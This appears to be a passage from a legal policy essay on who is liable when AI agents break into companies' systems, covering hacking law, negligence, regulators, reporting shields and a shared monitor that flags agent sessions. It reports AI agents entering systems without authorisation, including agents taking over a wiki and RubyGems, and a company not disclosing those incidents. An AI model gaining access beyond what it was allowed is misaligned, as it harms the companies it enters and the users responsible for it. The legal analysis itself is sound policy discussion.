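Prosecutors would struggle to convict an AI company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), they must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have told an agent to break into a real company. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't look to a charge under the law as it stands.

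Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate that the reports on OpenAI's incident would read like a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". His comparison is a good argument that the law has a gap, but it doesn't fill it, because an employee who broke in would have known what they were doing. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, argued that only the company responsible for the first incident could plead ignorance. But a company can know that agents sometimes break in without knowing that one is about to enter a particular company's systems, so Kajunju's point seems more useful for showing carelessness than for proving a crime.

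Critics also mention Robert Morris, whose program spread out of control across the internet in 1988. A court convicted him even though he hadn't meant to do so much damage. But the appeals court required proof that he had meant to enter other people's computers without permission, and that proof is missing here.

A ruling from the summer of 2026 shows how hard it can be to find a responsible person. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon's website for users. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a federal appeals court rejected an order against Perplexity and held that the hacking law treats a person, not an agent, as the one who gains access. In the wholesaler's case, that person might be the wholesaler or someone at provider A, but neither decided to enter company D's systems. Sokhansanj thinks Congress may need to act because the law assumes that a human intended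 the break-in (*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, 2026).

A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, because D would have to prove that A failed to take reasonable care, not that anyone at A intended the harm. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti comparing such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are voluntary, but a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful company does.

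D would still face obstacles. Many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and D has no contract with A. The wholesaler has a contract with A, but providers' terms usually limit what customers can recover. D would also need to know whose agent had visited it. No court has yet settled these questions for the summer's incidents, and Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

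The FTC can act without a victim's lawsuit. It demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, then sought testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in October 2026. The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It could order a company to change its practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation or make it compensate victims. The 2015 Act wouldn't have kept the documents from the FTC, because it leaves other legal demands for information in place.

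Europe's new product liability rules are due to apply from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and don't require proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damaged property or lost personal data. If an agent copied a freight firm's customer list, the firm couldn't claim compensation under these rules.

Parnes's complaint that the October practices neglect victims seems fair. The practices recommend that companies coordinate with the people affected, but a victim can't enforce a recommendation. Breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to notify customers, so D might have to tell its customers what A's agent had done, even though A had no clear duty to tell D. *Media Monitor* adds that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and that OpenAI disclosed neither case until outside researchers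 found it. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose them.

### Protecting the report but not the harm

Some companies want legal protection for both the report and the incident it describes. Their best argument is that reporting invites lawsuits, because victims who never learn of a break-in don't sue. Anthropic created a legal risk for itself when it told organisations about break-ins they hadn't noticed. A company that expects a large claim might decide not to search its old logs.

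But shielding a company that reports from liability for the harm itself would leave the victim to bear the loss. It would also reward carelessness, since a provider could skip expensive precautions and then escape liability by filing a report. The aviation waiver avoids this by excluding accidents, and it never stops an injured passenger from suing the airline.

The 2022 law on cyber incidents separates the two fairly well. Under the U.S. Code, nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report, and neither the report nor drafts written only to prepare it can serve as evidence in court, though the company's other records stay available. If Congress applied the same rule to agents, D's lawyers couldn't quote A's report, but they could still demand the session log and the monitor's alerts. The law also generally stops regulators from using a report against the company that filed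 it, though they may use facts they obtain elsewhere.

Competition law offers a way to reward honesty at less cost to victims. Under a 2004 US law, a cartel member that confesses under the Justice Department's leniency programme and helps the victims with their lawsuits pays only for the actual harm it caused. The other members may have to pay three times the victims' losses. Legislators could similarly waive fines for an AI company that reported promptly, kept its logs and told the victims, and increase the damages for one that hid an incident. A near miss has no victim, so a full waiver would deprive nobody of compensation.

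### When the operator fails

An operator will also make mistakes. It could have no protection from liability, protection only for mistakes made in good faith, or full immunity. The table shows how each option would apply to the invented case of the wholesaler's agent.

| What goes wrong | No shield | Good-faith shield | Full immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator overlooks the attempts on company C, and D loses its customer records | D can claim for ordinary carelessness | D must show that the operator knew of the danger or ignored an obvious one | D can claim only from A |
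| The operator wrongly warns that the wholesaler's agent is breaking in | The wholesaler can claim for lost business | The wholesaler must show that the operator knew the warning was false or didn't care | The wholesaler has no claim, even over a malicious warning |
| A thief takes the operator's records | Users and contributors can claim if security was careless | They can claim only if security was reckless | They bear the losses themselves |

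**A missed warning.** American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers, but someone who takes on the job may have to do it carefully. In *Indian Towing* (1955), a barge ran aground after the lamp in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to provide the light, but once it had led ships to rely on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working. D could make a similar argument if it had relied on the operator's warnings.

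Without a shield, such claims could ruin the operator. The monitor in the earlier example catches 80 of 100 harmful sessions a day, so it misses 7,300 a year. If each miss cost a victim $50,000, the losses would total $365 million. Most of the misses wouldn't be anyone's fault, but the operator would have to defend itself against many of the claims and would soon start to warn about almost everything. A good-faith shield would prevent this and still let D sue if an analyst had read the session on Monday night and gone home without telling anyone. Full immunity would bar even that claim, although D could still try to recover from A.

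**A false warning.** Suppose the wholesaler did have an account with C and its agent was using an old password. The operator warns A, cloud B and several suppliers, who all block the agent, and the wholesaler misses a week of orders. Businesses have won lawsuits over such false reports when the sender had no legal shield. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 award against a credit-reporting agency that had wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt.

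Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law from 1970, consumers normally can't sue a credit agency for defamation unless it acted with malice. In return, they can see their files and dispute them, and the agency must usually investigate within 30 days. This is a better model for an operator of shared monitoring than the safe harbour for suspicious activity reports (SARs), which gives customers no way to find mistakes.

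The right to sue may also depend on who saw the warning. TransUnion, another credit agency, had marked people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing only first and last names. In 2021 the Supreme Court let 1,853 people claim damages because TransUnion had sent the misleading alerts to other businesses, but not the 6,332 whose alerts had stayed in its files. An operator could therefore avoid much harm and many lawsuits by having an analyst check each flag before anyone outside sees it.

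A liability shield is hardest to justify for leaks. Any monitoring will miss some problems and raise some false alarms, but the operator controls its own security, and users can't protect records they may not know it holds. After thieves took data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company agreed to pay at least $575 million. An operator without a shield would have to weigh that risk before keeping another year of sessions. Full immunity would give it less reason to limit what it stores, and might also deter contributors, who would have to explain a leak to their customers.

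The 2015 Act wouldn't clearly protect an operator from liability for a theft. It protects monitoring and sharing that follow its rules, which include having security controls, and a theft is not sharing. A reasonable rule could protect an operator from liability for warnings it gives in good faith but leave it with ordinary liability for its security, perhaps capped so that a single theft didn't close the service.

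### Duties to warn

The 2015 Act creates no duty to warn anyone or to act on an indicator. This encourages companies to accept indicators, because they needn't fear a lawsuit over each one they ignore. But an operator that had seen an agent trying to enter D could warn no one without violating the Act.

California law has a narrower duty that might suit an operator. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to protect that person. Legislators later limited the duty to serious threats of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and protected therapists from liability if they try to tell the victim and the police. An operator's duty could begin only when an analyst confirms a threat to a particular company, and end when the operator has told that company and the deployer.

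Those who receive warnings may also need a duty. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm off New Jersey after the tugs towing them missed the weather forecasts for lack of working radios. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owners responsible, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A court might one day hold a large provider responsible if it refused to receive warnings about its agents. The 2015 Act doesn't itself make anyone liable for not taking part, and a shop with three employees could hardly be expected to watch for alerts all night.

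### Insurance and compensation

Insurance would let the operator pay a claim without going out of business, and an insurer might require better security before selling a policy. But insurers are wary of AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A single theft from a pool could also cause losses for every contributor at once.

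US law requires the owners of nuclear power plants to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the owners must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The contributors to a monitoring pool could share a large loss in the same way, which would give them a reason to check one another's security and the operator's. Small contributors would need a lower cap on what they owe, or the risk of a large bill would keep them from joining.

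If legislators gave the operator full immunity, they could set up a fund to pay the people it harmed. The United States did something similar for vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A small tax on each dose pays for the fund. An injured person must normally apply to it before suing, but needn't prove that anyone was careless. A fee on agent sessions could compensate D or the wholesaler in the same way. But such a fund would pay for an operator's mistakes without making the operator more careful, unless the fee rose after a bad year.

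### Notice and appeal

Few people whose agents were wrongly blocked would go to court over a lost day's work. They would mainly want to know what happened and get the agent running again. British bank customers have faced a similar problem. Banks closed more than 343,000 accounts in the 2021–22 financial year, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, often without giving a reason. Many closures were probably justified, but a customer who doesn't know the reason can't show that it is wrong.

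The British politician Nigel Farage was unusual in finding out why his bank closed his accounts. After Coutts, a private bank, closed them in 2023, he used data protection law to obtain its internal file, which discussed his political views as well as his finances. The head of the bank's parent company resigned. Since April 2026, British banks have had to give customers with new contracts 90 days' notice and a specific reason for most closures, with exceptions for suspected crime.

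An operator would also need exceptions to the notice requirement, because a notice could show someone directing a real attack what the monitor had detected. The operator could delay the notice for a few days with an outside reviewer's approval. It could also give a fairly general reason, such as repeated refused sign-ins at a supplier on Monday night, without revealing how many refusals set off the alarm.

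Under such rules, A would tell the wholesaler on Tuesday morning why its agent had stopped. The wholesaler would send proof of its account with C, and a person who hadn't made the original decision would check it within a day. If the warning was wrong, the operator would have to send a correction to everyone who had received it. Otherwise A might restart the agent while cloud B and the suppliers kept blocking it, and the wholesaler would have to appeal to each of them separately. With a fixed payment for each lost day, the wholesaler wouldn't have to prove what the missed orders were worth.
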